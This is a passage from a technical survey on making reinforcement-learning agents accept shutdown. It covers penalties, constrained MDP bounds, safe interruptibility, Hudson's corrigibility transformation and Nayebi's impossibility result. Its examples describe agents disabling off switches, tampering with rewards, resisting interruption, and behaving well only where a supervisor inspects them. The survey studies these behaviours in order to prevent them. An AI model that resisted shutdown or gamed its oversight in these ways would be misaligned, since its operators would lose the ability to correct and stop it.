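The gap can be nonzero if the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and wants guarantees for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in the first state, but the constraint requires it to visit the second. One action keeps it in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

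The worst case for the reward is a probability of 0.75, because the agent then leaves the first state more often. The worst case for the constraint is 0.25. No single environment is the worst for both, so a single occupancy measure can't describe both quantities, and the proof of zero gap no longer holds. With γ = 0.5, the constraint signal can total at most 2/9 in the worst case, so no policy can meet the total of 1 that Ma and colleagues require in their illustration of the gap. For a requirement of 1/9, their formulas give a constrained value of 1.700 and a dual value of 1.727, a gap of 0.027.

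The gap here is under 2 percent of the return, and it depends on when the agent may randomise. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the gap closes if the agent chooses at random between deterministic policies at the start of each episode. In their example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between always and never trying to move earns the full 1.727. Uncertainty also creates no gap when one environment is the worst for every policy. If the chance of a shutdown request in the warehouse lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case would be 0.6 whatever the agent did, and the cost would still count only button presses. The return would remain a straight line in x, and the gap would stay at zero.

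Ma and colleagues respond to the gap with an algorithm that uses no penalty. Whenever the agent violates the constraint, the algorithm improves its worst-case performance on that constraint, and otherwise it optimises the reward. In a grid where the agent might slip, the algorithm learned the longer, safer path, while a version that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest path and risked violating the constraint.

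### How much return a fixed penalty can cost

Many designers choose a penalty by hand and never solve the dual problem. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, calculate how much of the original return this can take away. Their own penalty measures how far the outcomes of an action differ from those the designer prefers, but the bounds apply to any fixed cost signal between 0 and some maximum C_max. If π₀ is the best policy without the penalty and π_λ the best policy with it, then

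V(π₀) − V(π_λ) ≤ λ (C(π₀) − C(π_λ)) ≤ λ C_max / (1 − γ)

In the button example, a penalty of 5 stops the agent from pressing and lowers its return by 4, while the first bound on this loss is 5. A penalty of 3 changes nothing, and the first bound is correctly zero. A designer can use the second bound before training because computing it doesn't require knowing either policy.

Wu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the penalty to leave the best policy unchanged: λ C_max / (1 − γ) is smaller than the return lost by choosing the second-best action in any state. This is reassuring when the penalty is only meant to guide learning, but if the best policy disables the off switch, a penalty this small will not prevent that.

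Large penalties limit the cost. If rewards lie between −R and R, the penalised policy's cost exceeds the lowest achievable cost by at most 2R / (λ(1 − γ)). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires a penalty of λ = 2,000. For a cost signal that goes up to 1, the bound on lost return is then 20,000, although the returns of any two policies differ by at most 20. These bounds alone can therefore guarantee a small loss of return or little interference, but generally not both.

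These results describe the best policies, which training may not find. In a test where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door, Wu and colleagues added a small penalty based on the distance to the target. After two million steps, the agent succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent without the penalty. The comparison used only three training runs per setting. The penalty also gave the agent information about where to go, which a penalty for interfering with shutdown would not do.

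### A budget of exactly zero

Full corrigibility sets the budget to zero, and no policy can stay strictly below that, so Slater's condition fails and the theorems of Paternain, Calvo-Fullana, Huang and their colleagues no longer apply. The duality gap can still be zero, because in a finite environment the constrained problem is a linear program, and a linear program with an optimal solution has the same value as its dual even when Slater's condition fails.

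The button example is easier at a budget of zero, where the designer doesn't have to set the penalty to one exact number. D(λ) is 9 − λ for penalties below 4 and stays at 5 for all higher ones, and any penalty above 4 makes never pressing the only best policy. A large enough penalty also works in every other finite environment that has a corrigible policy, because the slope of the graph at a budget of zero is finite there. A penalty above that slope outweighs any gain from interference, so the agent follows the best corrigible policy and its loss of return equals the performance cost.

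The designer still has to find a large enough penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, one press that unlocks the maximum reward from then on could be worth up to 100, so the penalty may have to exceed that. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) suggests practical rules for choosing penalties that enforce safety. Learning the penalty from violations after deployment would allow the very violations it is meant to prevent. With state augmentation, an initial multiplier of 0 and a step size of 1, the agent would press the button at least four times before it stopped for good.

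A finite penalty may not be enough when training includes a KL term. If the original model sometimes interferes, the formula for x above gives a positive probability of pressing at every finite penalty. At a penalty of 10, the agent still disables its off switch in about one episode in 400. The duality gap is zero here too, but the bound only approaches the constrained value as the penalty grows without limit. At a budget of zero, the guarantee for neural networks also puts no limit on the loss, because it relies on the multiplier for a slightly smaller budget. No policy can meet a negative budget, so that multiplier is infinite.

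## What it costs to learn a constrained policy

An agent that does not know its environment has to find the best constrained policy by trial and error, and it usually earns less than that policy while it is still learning. Researchers measure this cost of learning as regret. If the agent follows policy πₖ in episode k, and π* is the best policy within the budget, its regret over K episodes is

regret(K) = Σ [V(π*) − V(πₖ)]

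Compared with an agent that follows the best unconstrained policy from the start, the learning agent loses

K × (performance cost) + regret(K)

In the button example with a budget of zero, the first term adds 4 for every episode. With a good learning algorithm, the second term grows more slowly than K. If it grows in proportion to √K, running a hundred times as many episodes makes it only ten times as large, so its average per episode falls to a tenth.

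Sample complexity is another measure of how hard a policy is to learn. It is the number of observations or episodes an agent needs to return, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best one. If average regret over K episodes falls as 1/√K, reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² episodes.

Almost all the bounds in this literature are for tabular problems, in which the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. They therefore apply to the warehouse but not to a language model. They also describe the worst case and leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of episodes needed for learning scales but give only a rough idea of how many a particular agent needs.

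### Allowing small violations, or none

Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy that the algorithm returns may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. In both cases its return may fall short of the best constrained return by ε. The algorithm has a simulator that supplies a random next state for any state and action, and the number of samples it needs is of the order of

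relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ζ the Slater constant. The relaxed bound is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so a constraint adds nothing to the order of the sample complexity if small violations are acceptable. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which means that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

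The extra factor in the strict bound comes from the need for a safety margin. The algorithm can only estimate a policy's cost, so it has to aim below the budget by at least its estimation error. Given the limit on the multiplier, tightening the budget by Δ can lower the return by up to Δ / (ζ(1 − γ)). To lose no more than ε, the algorithm has to keep Δ at or below εζ(1 − γ), so it must estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε with εζ(1 − γ) in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

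Many agents have no simulator and must learn from whole episodes in the environment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that such an agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility, where H is the horizon, or number of steps in an episode. Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ². The table applies both formulas to a problem with 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, a maximum return of 10 and an accuracy of 0.5.

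| Slater constant (ζ) | H²/ζ² | Episodes, small violations allowed | Episodes, no violation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 320,000 | 32 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 320,000 | 3.2 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 320,000 | 320 billion |

The third column is less attractive than it looks because its accuracy of 0.5 applies to the constraint as well as to the return. The share of episodes in which the agent interferes with shutdown could therefore exceed its budget by 50 percentage points.

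As in the button example, the Slater constant ζ equals the budget whenever some policy never interferes. A budget of one interference in ten episodes therefore gives ζ = 0.1, and one in a hundred gives ζ = 0.01. Each tenfold cut in the budget means that learning a strictly feasible policy takes a hundred times as many samples.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows with 1/(ε²ζ²) when the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the simulator algorithm to several constraints and find that m constraints multiply the relaxed bound by m and the strict bound by m³. With separate budgets for pressing the button, blocking requests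 and delaying a shutdown, these factors would be 3 and 27. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and a better one might need fewer samples.

### Why a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one

Strict feasibility restricts only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During learning, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried so that the agent explores them, which can push the agent over its budget. Liu and colleagues limit these violations too, but they sum the differences between cost and budget over all episodes, so episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

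Suppose the agent in the button example has a budget of 0.1, never presses the button in the first nine episodes, and always presses it in the tenth. The best constrained return is 5.4. The agent earns 5 in each of the first nine episodes and 9 in the tenth.

| | Each of episodes 1–9 | Episode 10 | Sum | Sum of positive values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost minus budget | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
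| Best constrained return minus return | 0.4 | −3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

This agent has zero regret and zero violation by the ordinary sums. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. They define strong regret and strong violation, which count only the positive values, so that nothing can offset a bad episode. The ordinary sums are called weak regret and weak violation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero weak regret and still be unsafe in every second episode. They compare this to crashing a car into a wall and making up for it by driving too cautiously the next time.

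The weak measures are especially unsuitable for shutdown. An operator usually asks an agent to stop because of what it is doing at that moment. If the agent resists, accepting a later request does not undo the damage. Episodic models also assume that every episode starts with a working off switch, but in practice an operator may never be able to stop an agent that has disabled its switch.

Because the budget limits only the expected cost, an agent that presses the button with probability 0.1 in every episode has a strong violation of zero, even though it presses just as often as the agent in the table. At a budget of zero, no episode can offset another's violation, so weak and strong violation both equal the expected number of times the agent interferes.

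### Progress on strong violation

The first bounds on the strong measures came from an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that uses linear programming. In each episode, it picks the most favourable model of the environment that fits the data so far and solves a linear program for the best policy in that model. Strong regret and strong violation both grow in proportion to √K. The proof assumes only that some policy satisfies the constraint, and no margin is needed.

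Solving a large linear program in every episode is slow, so most practical methods adjust a penalty instead. Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for these methods, whose policies tend to swing between extremes. They left open whether a penalty method could do better.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved strong regret bounds of order √K in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used an augmented Lagrangian, which damps oscillations during learning by penalising the square of each violation. But the designer has to supply a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, along with a lower limit on that margin. The agent starts by repeating this policy to learn about the environment, and the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the margin. Müller and colleagues consider it realistic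 to have such a policy in some settings, such as a race track, where driving very slowly would satisfy the constraint.

The 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues requires only that such a policy exist. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices random and shrinks the multiplier a little at every update. Together, these changes make the policy settle down, but the algorithm's bound is much weaker, of order K^0.93. After a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, while √K is 1,000. A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes, since at most K^0.93/ε of them can exceed the budget by ε or more. For ε = 0.5, that limit is 760,000 episodes out of a million, so the guarantee is of little use until the agent has run for far longer.

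The new algorithm did better in simulation than in theory. On random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, it converged to a safe policy, while the ordinary penalty method kept violating the constraint throughout the run. The ordinary method scored better on the weak measures. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment, because with the settings from their proof the benefit would have taken many episodes to appear.

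Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, then used an efficient penalty method to bring the bounds on both strong regret and strong violation back to order √K. The method does not need a known safe policy, but its guarantee covers the average over training, not the last policy's behavior.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives a stronger safety guarantee but allows more regret. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns. In each episode, the margin is subtracted from the possible violation and added to the possible loss of reward. If the margin never shrinks faster than the learning errors, violations eventually stop, and their total stays nearly constant however long the agent runs. The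 errors can shrink as slowly as k^(−1/6), where k is the episode number, so the margin must shrink that slowly too. Summed over K episodes, this margin gives strong regret of order K^(5/6).

| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Assumption about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | √K | One exists |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | √K | Designer knows one with a margin |
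| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | One with a margin exists |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | Designer need not know one |
| Zuo, Wang and He | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | One with a margin exists |

A nearly constant total violation can still be large. At the start, FlexDOME's margin may be wider than any policy can satisfy, and the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode until the margin is narrow enough. The margin takes about a million episodes to shrink to a tenth of its initial size. In their experiments, Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to make the agent less cautious. With this smaller margin, FlexDOME kept violations near zero in problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and had slightly more regret than the best earlier algorithm of its type. The experiments support the design, but they don't test the margin for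 which the theorem holds.

### The policy that operators deploy

Many guarantees for penalty methods, including the original sample-complexity bounds, apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the operators pick one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly. For example, a mixture of nine policies that never disable the off switch and one that always does meets a budget of 0.1. But if the operators pick the tenth policy and keep it, their agent will disable its off switch every time.

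Last-iterate guarantees avoid this problem by applying to the final policy itself. To give such a guarantee in a known environment, the 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ policy updates, which is 10 billion for ε = 0.1. Lu and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε^3.5, or about 3,000, for problems with discounting. These figures leave out the experience an agent would need to learn about its environment.

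Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, include that experience. For tabular problems, they reduce the number of episodes needed from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, those terms are 100 trillion and one million. They also extend the guarantee to some problems with too many states to list, such as linear constrained MDPs, where a fixed set of features describes each state and action and the number of episodes depends on the number of features. The proofs still require a policy with a positive margin, and the test used a small artificial problem. To rely on such a guarantee for a real system, an operator would first have to show that the system has the assumed structure.

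### Learning never to interfere

A rule of never interfering has a budget of zero, so the Slater constant is zero and the bounds for strict feasibility become infinite. This happens because an agent cannot establish from any finite amount of experience that a probability is exactly zero. If an action set off the button once in a million tries, an agent could take it a thousand times and almost certainly never see that happen. Learning such a rule by experience also requires breaking it because, as Müller and colleagues observe, an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

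The designer can avoid this difficulty if they know in advance which actions count as interference and which states each action might lead to. They don't need to know the exact transition probabilities. Deleting the unsafe actions then leaves an ordinary MDP, which the agent can learn in about SAH³/ε² episodes without ever interfering.

Without this knowledge, the agent will sometimes interfere, but how often it does so can still be limited. Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method doesn't need a margin, so it works at a budget of zero. Zuo and colleagues, who study rules that hold at every step, likewise assume only that a safe policy exists. Their bound on total violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². With S = 20 states, A = 4 actions and a horizon of H = 10, the bound is about 250,000 over K = 1 million episodes and about a million over 100 million episodes, or one interference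 per hundred episodes.

If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, violations grow only with a power of the logarithm of K. A cost signal of 0 for ordinary actions and 1 for interference meets this condition, and the agent needs few tries to tell the two apart. Traps are harder to learn about because an action that rarely leads to a state with no safe way out looks harmless most of the time.

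Zuo and colleagues also find that a safety rule can make learning easier by removing the actions with the most random outcomes, because an agent needs less experience when its returns vary less. In the button example, however, the corrigible policy has the more variable return. It takes the direct route, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, while the detour always returns 9.

A known safe policy removes violations during learning altogether if the budget is above zero. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an algorithm that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the safe policy and a new one it wants to try. The probability of choosing the safe policy is

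(w − d) / (w − β)

where d is the budget, β is the cost of the safe policy and w is the highest cost that the new policy could plausibly have. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the safe policy never presses the button. If the new policy might press it every time, the agent uses the safe policy in 90 percent of episodes. Once the data show that the new policy presses at most 20 percent of the time, this falls to 50 percent. The expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability.

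Zuo and Stradi prove that the best achievable regret is of order √K/ζ + 1/(ζm), where m is the margin of the safe policy that the designer supplies. If that safe policy never interferes, both ζ and m equal the budget. Over a million episodes, the bound is then about 10,000 for a budget of 0.1 and 110,000 for a budget of 0.01. At a budget of zero, the coin picks the safe policy over any new policy that might interfere with probability w/w, or 1, so the agent repeats the safe policy forever and never finds out whether a better one exists.

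Operators who can tolerate a very small rate of interference can train with far fewer episodes than strict feasibility requires. Suppose they accept one interference in a hundred episodes. They could set a budget of 0.01 and demand that the final policy never exceed it, which in the problem with 20 states takes on the order of 320 billion episodes for an accuracy of 0.5. Or they could set a budget of 0.005 and let the policy exceed it by up to 0.005, which still keeps interference to at most one in a hundred episodes. The relaxed bound then gives 3.2 billion episodes, a hundredth as many, and the return is within 0.005 of the best for that budget.

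Even 3.2 billion episodes are practical only in simulation, where the agent can disable its off switch without consequences. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the simulator is. If an action never sets off the button in the simulator but sometimes does in the real warehouse, no number of simulated episodes will reveal the difference.

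## Proofs about agents designed to accept interruption or new goals

Designers can choose a learning algorithm or a goal that gives an agent nothing to gain from interfering with shutdown, instead of restraining it with a budget or a penalty. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an off switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it. Several proofs show that particular designs achieve this.

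### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions change the robot's task. Going outside now often earns nothing, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

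Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the agent follows a fixed rule such as "stop moving" instead of its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes optimal for a world with no further interruptions.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, meets this definition. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

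r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. The action that the agent really takes next does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference if an operator forces that action. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses r + γQ(s′, a′) instead, where a′ is the action really taken. If operators force the agent to stop, the low value of stopping enters the estimate, and the agent learns to avoid places where this happens.

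Suppose a shutdown request in the simple warehouse replaces the agent's action on the request tile with "stop". Q-learning values the tile at 10, the return from walking on, and takes the direct route. Sarsa averages the 10 from walking on with the 0 from stopping, values the tile at 5, and takes the detour to the button, which returns 9. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change to the update, taking a′ from the agent's own policy even when the operator overrides the agent's action.

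The corrected agent still receives an average reward of only 5, because operators stop it half the time. Safe interruptibility therefore leaves the performance loss at 4, but it changes the learned policy so that the agent does not try to avoid this loss.

### What asymptotic optimality leaves out

The proofs for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa assume that the MDP is finite, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent that much exploration, since an agent that operators always stop in a corridor never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions at first, and fewer as time goes on.

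In one schedule, the chance of ignoring an interruption at step t can be as high as 1/log t. At that limit, it is still about 7 percent after a million steps and falls to 1 percent only after more than 10⁴³ steps. In another schedule, the chance depends on the number of visits to each state and can fall to 1 percent after 10,000 visits. The designer can also scale down the chance in either schedule, so that the agent obeys more often from the start but explores less.

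The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how long learning takes or how much reward the agent loses in the meantime. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for a theoretical agent that can learn in any computable, deterministic environment. This version only requires the agent's average shortfall to vanish over time, and it measures that shortfall against an optimal policy that starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. If the agent has driven off a cliff, the optimal policy also starts at the bottom, so the fall doesn't count as a loss.

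The guarantee also does not account for the return lost to later interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5 in which an agent can stay and receive a reward of 0.9 per step, or move on and receive 1 per step. After it moves on, operators may force it to take an action that gives no reward.

| | Moving on | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 2 | 1.8 |
| Interruption at least half the time | Less than 1.75 | 1.8 |
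| Interruption almost certain | At most about 1.5 | 1.8 |

The safely interruptible policy is to move on, and it is better by 0.2 on the theorem's measure. But an operator who interrupts the agent almost every time would lose about 0.3 or more by using this policy.

### How other algorithms respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule that replaces an agent's actions. Its modified-action MDP adds to an ordinary MDP the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before deciding whether to step in.

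"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. The same holds for "virtual" Sarsa, which uses the agent's intended next action in its updates. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurs, so it takes future overrides into account but ignores any override of its current action, and it may not converge. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take every override into account.

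Langlois and Everitt illustrate the differences with an agent that chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10 percent of the time. The average returns below follow from these rewards, without discounting.

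| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy earns the highest return by behaving well only where the supervisor is looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low returns, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Because these two agents ignore oversight, they earn 5.3 less than the evolution strategy, as measured by the flawed reward.

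An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores other changes to its actions, including harmful ones. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the reverse.

Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing how to record each event. If they treat drunkenness as part of how the environment responds to the agent's intended moves, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid it. Treating shutdown the same way can undo safe interruptibility. If the warehouse agent used Q-learning and experienced shutdown as a change in the world, such as a loss of power, it would value the direct route at 5 and take the detour.

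Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods are easy to make safely interruptible. These include policy-gradient methods, which developers now use to train language models.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson lets the agent know about its off switch and changes the agent's goal. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function and a discount factor, and treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update request sent through the proper channels would not change the agent's best actions.

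The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse requests without losing reward. Each action comes in two versions, one that refuses any request arriving during that step and one that accepts it. With its original goal, the warehouse agent would then not need the detour and would take the direct route, for a return of 10.

The designer then replaces the original goal with one that looks only one step ahead. The reward for an action is the return that the agent could expect under the original goal if it took the action, refused any request and went on pursuing that goal. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, so refusing gains it nothing. A small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie:

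reward for refusing = Q(s, a with refusal)

reward for accepting = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ

With a bonus of 1, the values in the warehouse are:

| Action | Return under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent's best choice is now to take the direct route and accept a shutdown. It receives the bonus for being ready to accept even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also receives the reward for an action after choosing it but before carrying it out, so the action can't alter the agent's reward or beliefs until the agent has already received that reward.

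### Which return the no-cost theorem counts

Hudson's theorem applies to any goal that gives no reward for its own survival. It states that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, up to the first update request, an agent pursuing it collects as much of the original reward as an agent pursuing the original goal.

In the warehouse, no request arrives in half the episodes, and both agents earn 10. In the other half, reward is counted only up to the request, which arrives before either agent reaches the target, so both earn 0. Both agents therefore average 5, and the measured cost is zero. When reward is counted over whole episodes, the agent that refuses requests averages 10 and the corrigible agent averages 5.

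Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better. Hudson measures performance over whole episodes but assumes that requests never take effect, so the agent keeps its goal throughout. Measured this way, the transformed goal achieves the maximum return of 10 in the warehouse.

The ranking can change when requests do take effect. Suppose a different goal rewards the agent for taking the detour itself, and the agent presses the button on the way. Its best actions don't depend on whether requests take effect, so the goal meets Hudson's definition of corrigibility. But the agent disables the off switch and earns a return of 9, while an agent with the transformed goal earns 5. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

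The theorem also assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Hudson expects exceptions to favour corrigible agents, since people are more likely to cooperate with them. Exceptions could also work against such agents. For example, someone with access to the shutdown channel who wanted a task to fail might use it more often on an agent known to comply.

Agents that build other agents need an extended version of the transformation, which adds a penalty for creating incorrigible ones. Hudson proves a similar no-cost theorem for this version, but it measures return under the original goal with the penalty already included. If creating an incorrigible helper would yield a return of 12 before the penalty and the best alternative would yield 9, the agent gives up 3 to avoid the penalty, and the theorem does not count this as a loss.

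### When refusing is not free or reliable

The transformation only discourages the agent from blocking requests if blocking them takes extra effort. Suppose the button stood on the direct route, so that pressing it took no extra time. Walking to the target would then be worth 10 whether or not the agent pressed the button, so it might press it. Hudson proposes building shutdown channels that always take at least a little effort to disrupt.

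The method also depends on refusal working reliably. If refusal failed with probability p, the direct route with refusal would return 10 − 5p, and the agent would prefer the detour once p exceeded 0.2. If the detour reduced the reward by only 0.1, the agent would prefer it once p exceeded 0.02. In online discussion of the method, Hudson suggested basing the reward on the return expected if refusal succeeds, which would remove the incentive to take the detour.

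In realistic environments, nobody can calculate the values under refusal, so part of the agent's neural network has to estimate them. Much of the data is easy to get, because refusing and accepting lead to the same outcome when no request arrives. Data on what happens after a refused request is harder to get, because a corrigible agent never refuses one. Hudson therefore proposes that the system sometimes reject a request at random even when the agent accepts it, and conjectures that the rejection rate could fall to zero over time. If the rate were 10 percent and each rejection were independent, at least one of three repeated requests would get through 99.9 percent of the time.

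Errors in the estimates can also make the agent interfere. The direct route is worth 1 more than the detour, so an agent that overestimates the detour by more than 1 would go to the button. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the agent can earn it on either route.

One commenter objected that learning these values requires many training steps in the non-corrigible environment, which seemed feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that starting from a pretrained model with good knowledge of the world would speed this up considerably, and that training advanced agents outside a simulation is difficult in general. When the commenter asked how the method would work with policy gradients, Hudson suggested sampling several actions, estimating the value of each, and shifting the policy towards those with above-average values.

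Another objection challenged the assumption that agents judge each action by what it causes, because language models can reason in other ways. Hudson agreed that they can, but expected training to select against such reasoning. Hudson suggested fine-tuning if it did not, but doubted that fine-tuning would be robust. Hudson also accepts that implementing the transformation may take extra data and computing power. The theorem does not account for these requirements because it compares agents that have already learned their goals.

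### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can secure all five desiderata from Soares and colleagues across a class of environments with the following features. The agent observes its surroundings only partially and maximises its discounted return. It receives zero reward forever if it shuts down, but it can tamper with its reward to receive a constant amount greater than twice the largest genuine reward. Some catastrophic states carry a positive reward because the designer's proxy is wrong.

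The proof shows that the agent won't shut down as long as it expects a positive return from continuing, and that it tampers with its reward whenever it can. If genuine rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, for example, the agent can get a return of at most 10 without tampering but more than 20 with it. The agent also goes through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a valuable enough resource.

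Hudson's transformed goal is also a single reward, but this does not contradict Nayebi's result, which assumes a discount factor above zero. The transformed goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent counts only the reward for its current choice and gains nothing from a higher reward later.

Nayebi's result is compatible with the finding that a large enough penalty enforces corrigibility in any finite environment that has a corrigible policy, because that finding assumes the penalty stays in force, whereas tampering erases it. A designer might try to penalise tampering itself, but Nayebi's proof does not allow for this, because it counts the inflated reward from the very step on which the agent tampers.

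### What ranking the objectives can cost

Nayebi's solution is the ranking described earlier, which scores each objective separately, with deference first and task reward last. In the one-step version, the agent can wait for a human to approve its action, act without approval, or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two options score −1. The low-impact score falls whenever the agent changes how well it could achieve a set of other goals, such as keeping shutdown possible.

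If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. It also earns the most task reward of any policy that does all this. The weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task reward and c is the smallest impact that the measure can detect. With B = 10 and c = 0.01, the factor is 2,000.

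The theorem doesn't quantify how much task reward is lost to the ranking. A separate result guarantees an expected task reward of at least zero if the human stops the agent whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, and if the expected value of an immediate shutdown is not negative. This guarantee is weak, since an agent that averaged 0.01 in the warehouse would meet it, although the best corrigible policy returns 5. The guarantee also fails without an attentive human. In Nayebi's example, the human approves everything and a fully corrigible agent returns −2, while shutting down would have returned −1.

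The model has no penalty for waiting for approval, but in practice waiting takes time. Suppose a target is ten actions away, each approval takes as long as an action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward then arrives after 20 steps instead of 10, which lowers the discounted return by 65 percent. Mistaken refusals add to the loss, because in the multi-step version a refusal shuts the agent down permanently. If the human wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless actions, an agent that needs ten approvals to finish a task has only a 60 percent chance of finishing it.

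Ranking low impact above the task can reduce task performance even more. The agent will give up any amount of task reward to avoid the smallest impact that the measure registers. A robot assigned to clear a blocked corridor might leave the boxes where they are if moving them registered as an impact and standing still did not. The size of the loss depends on which effects the designer measures. An operator who only needs the agent to stop on request could avoid this loss by leaving out the low-impact objective.

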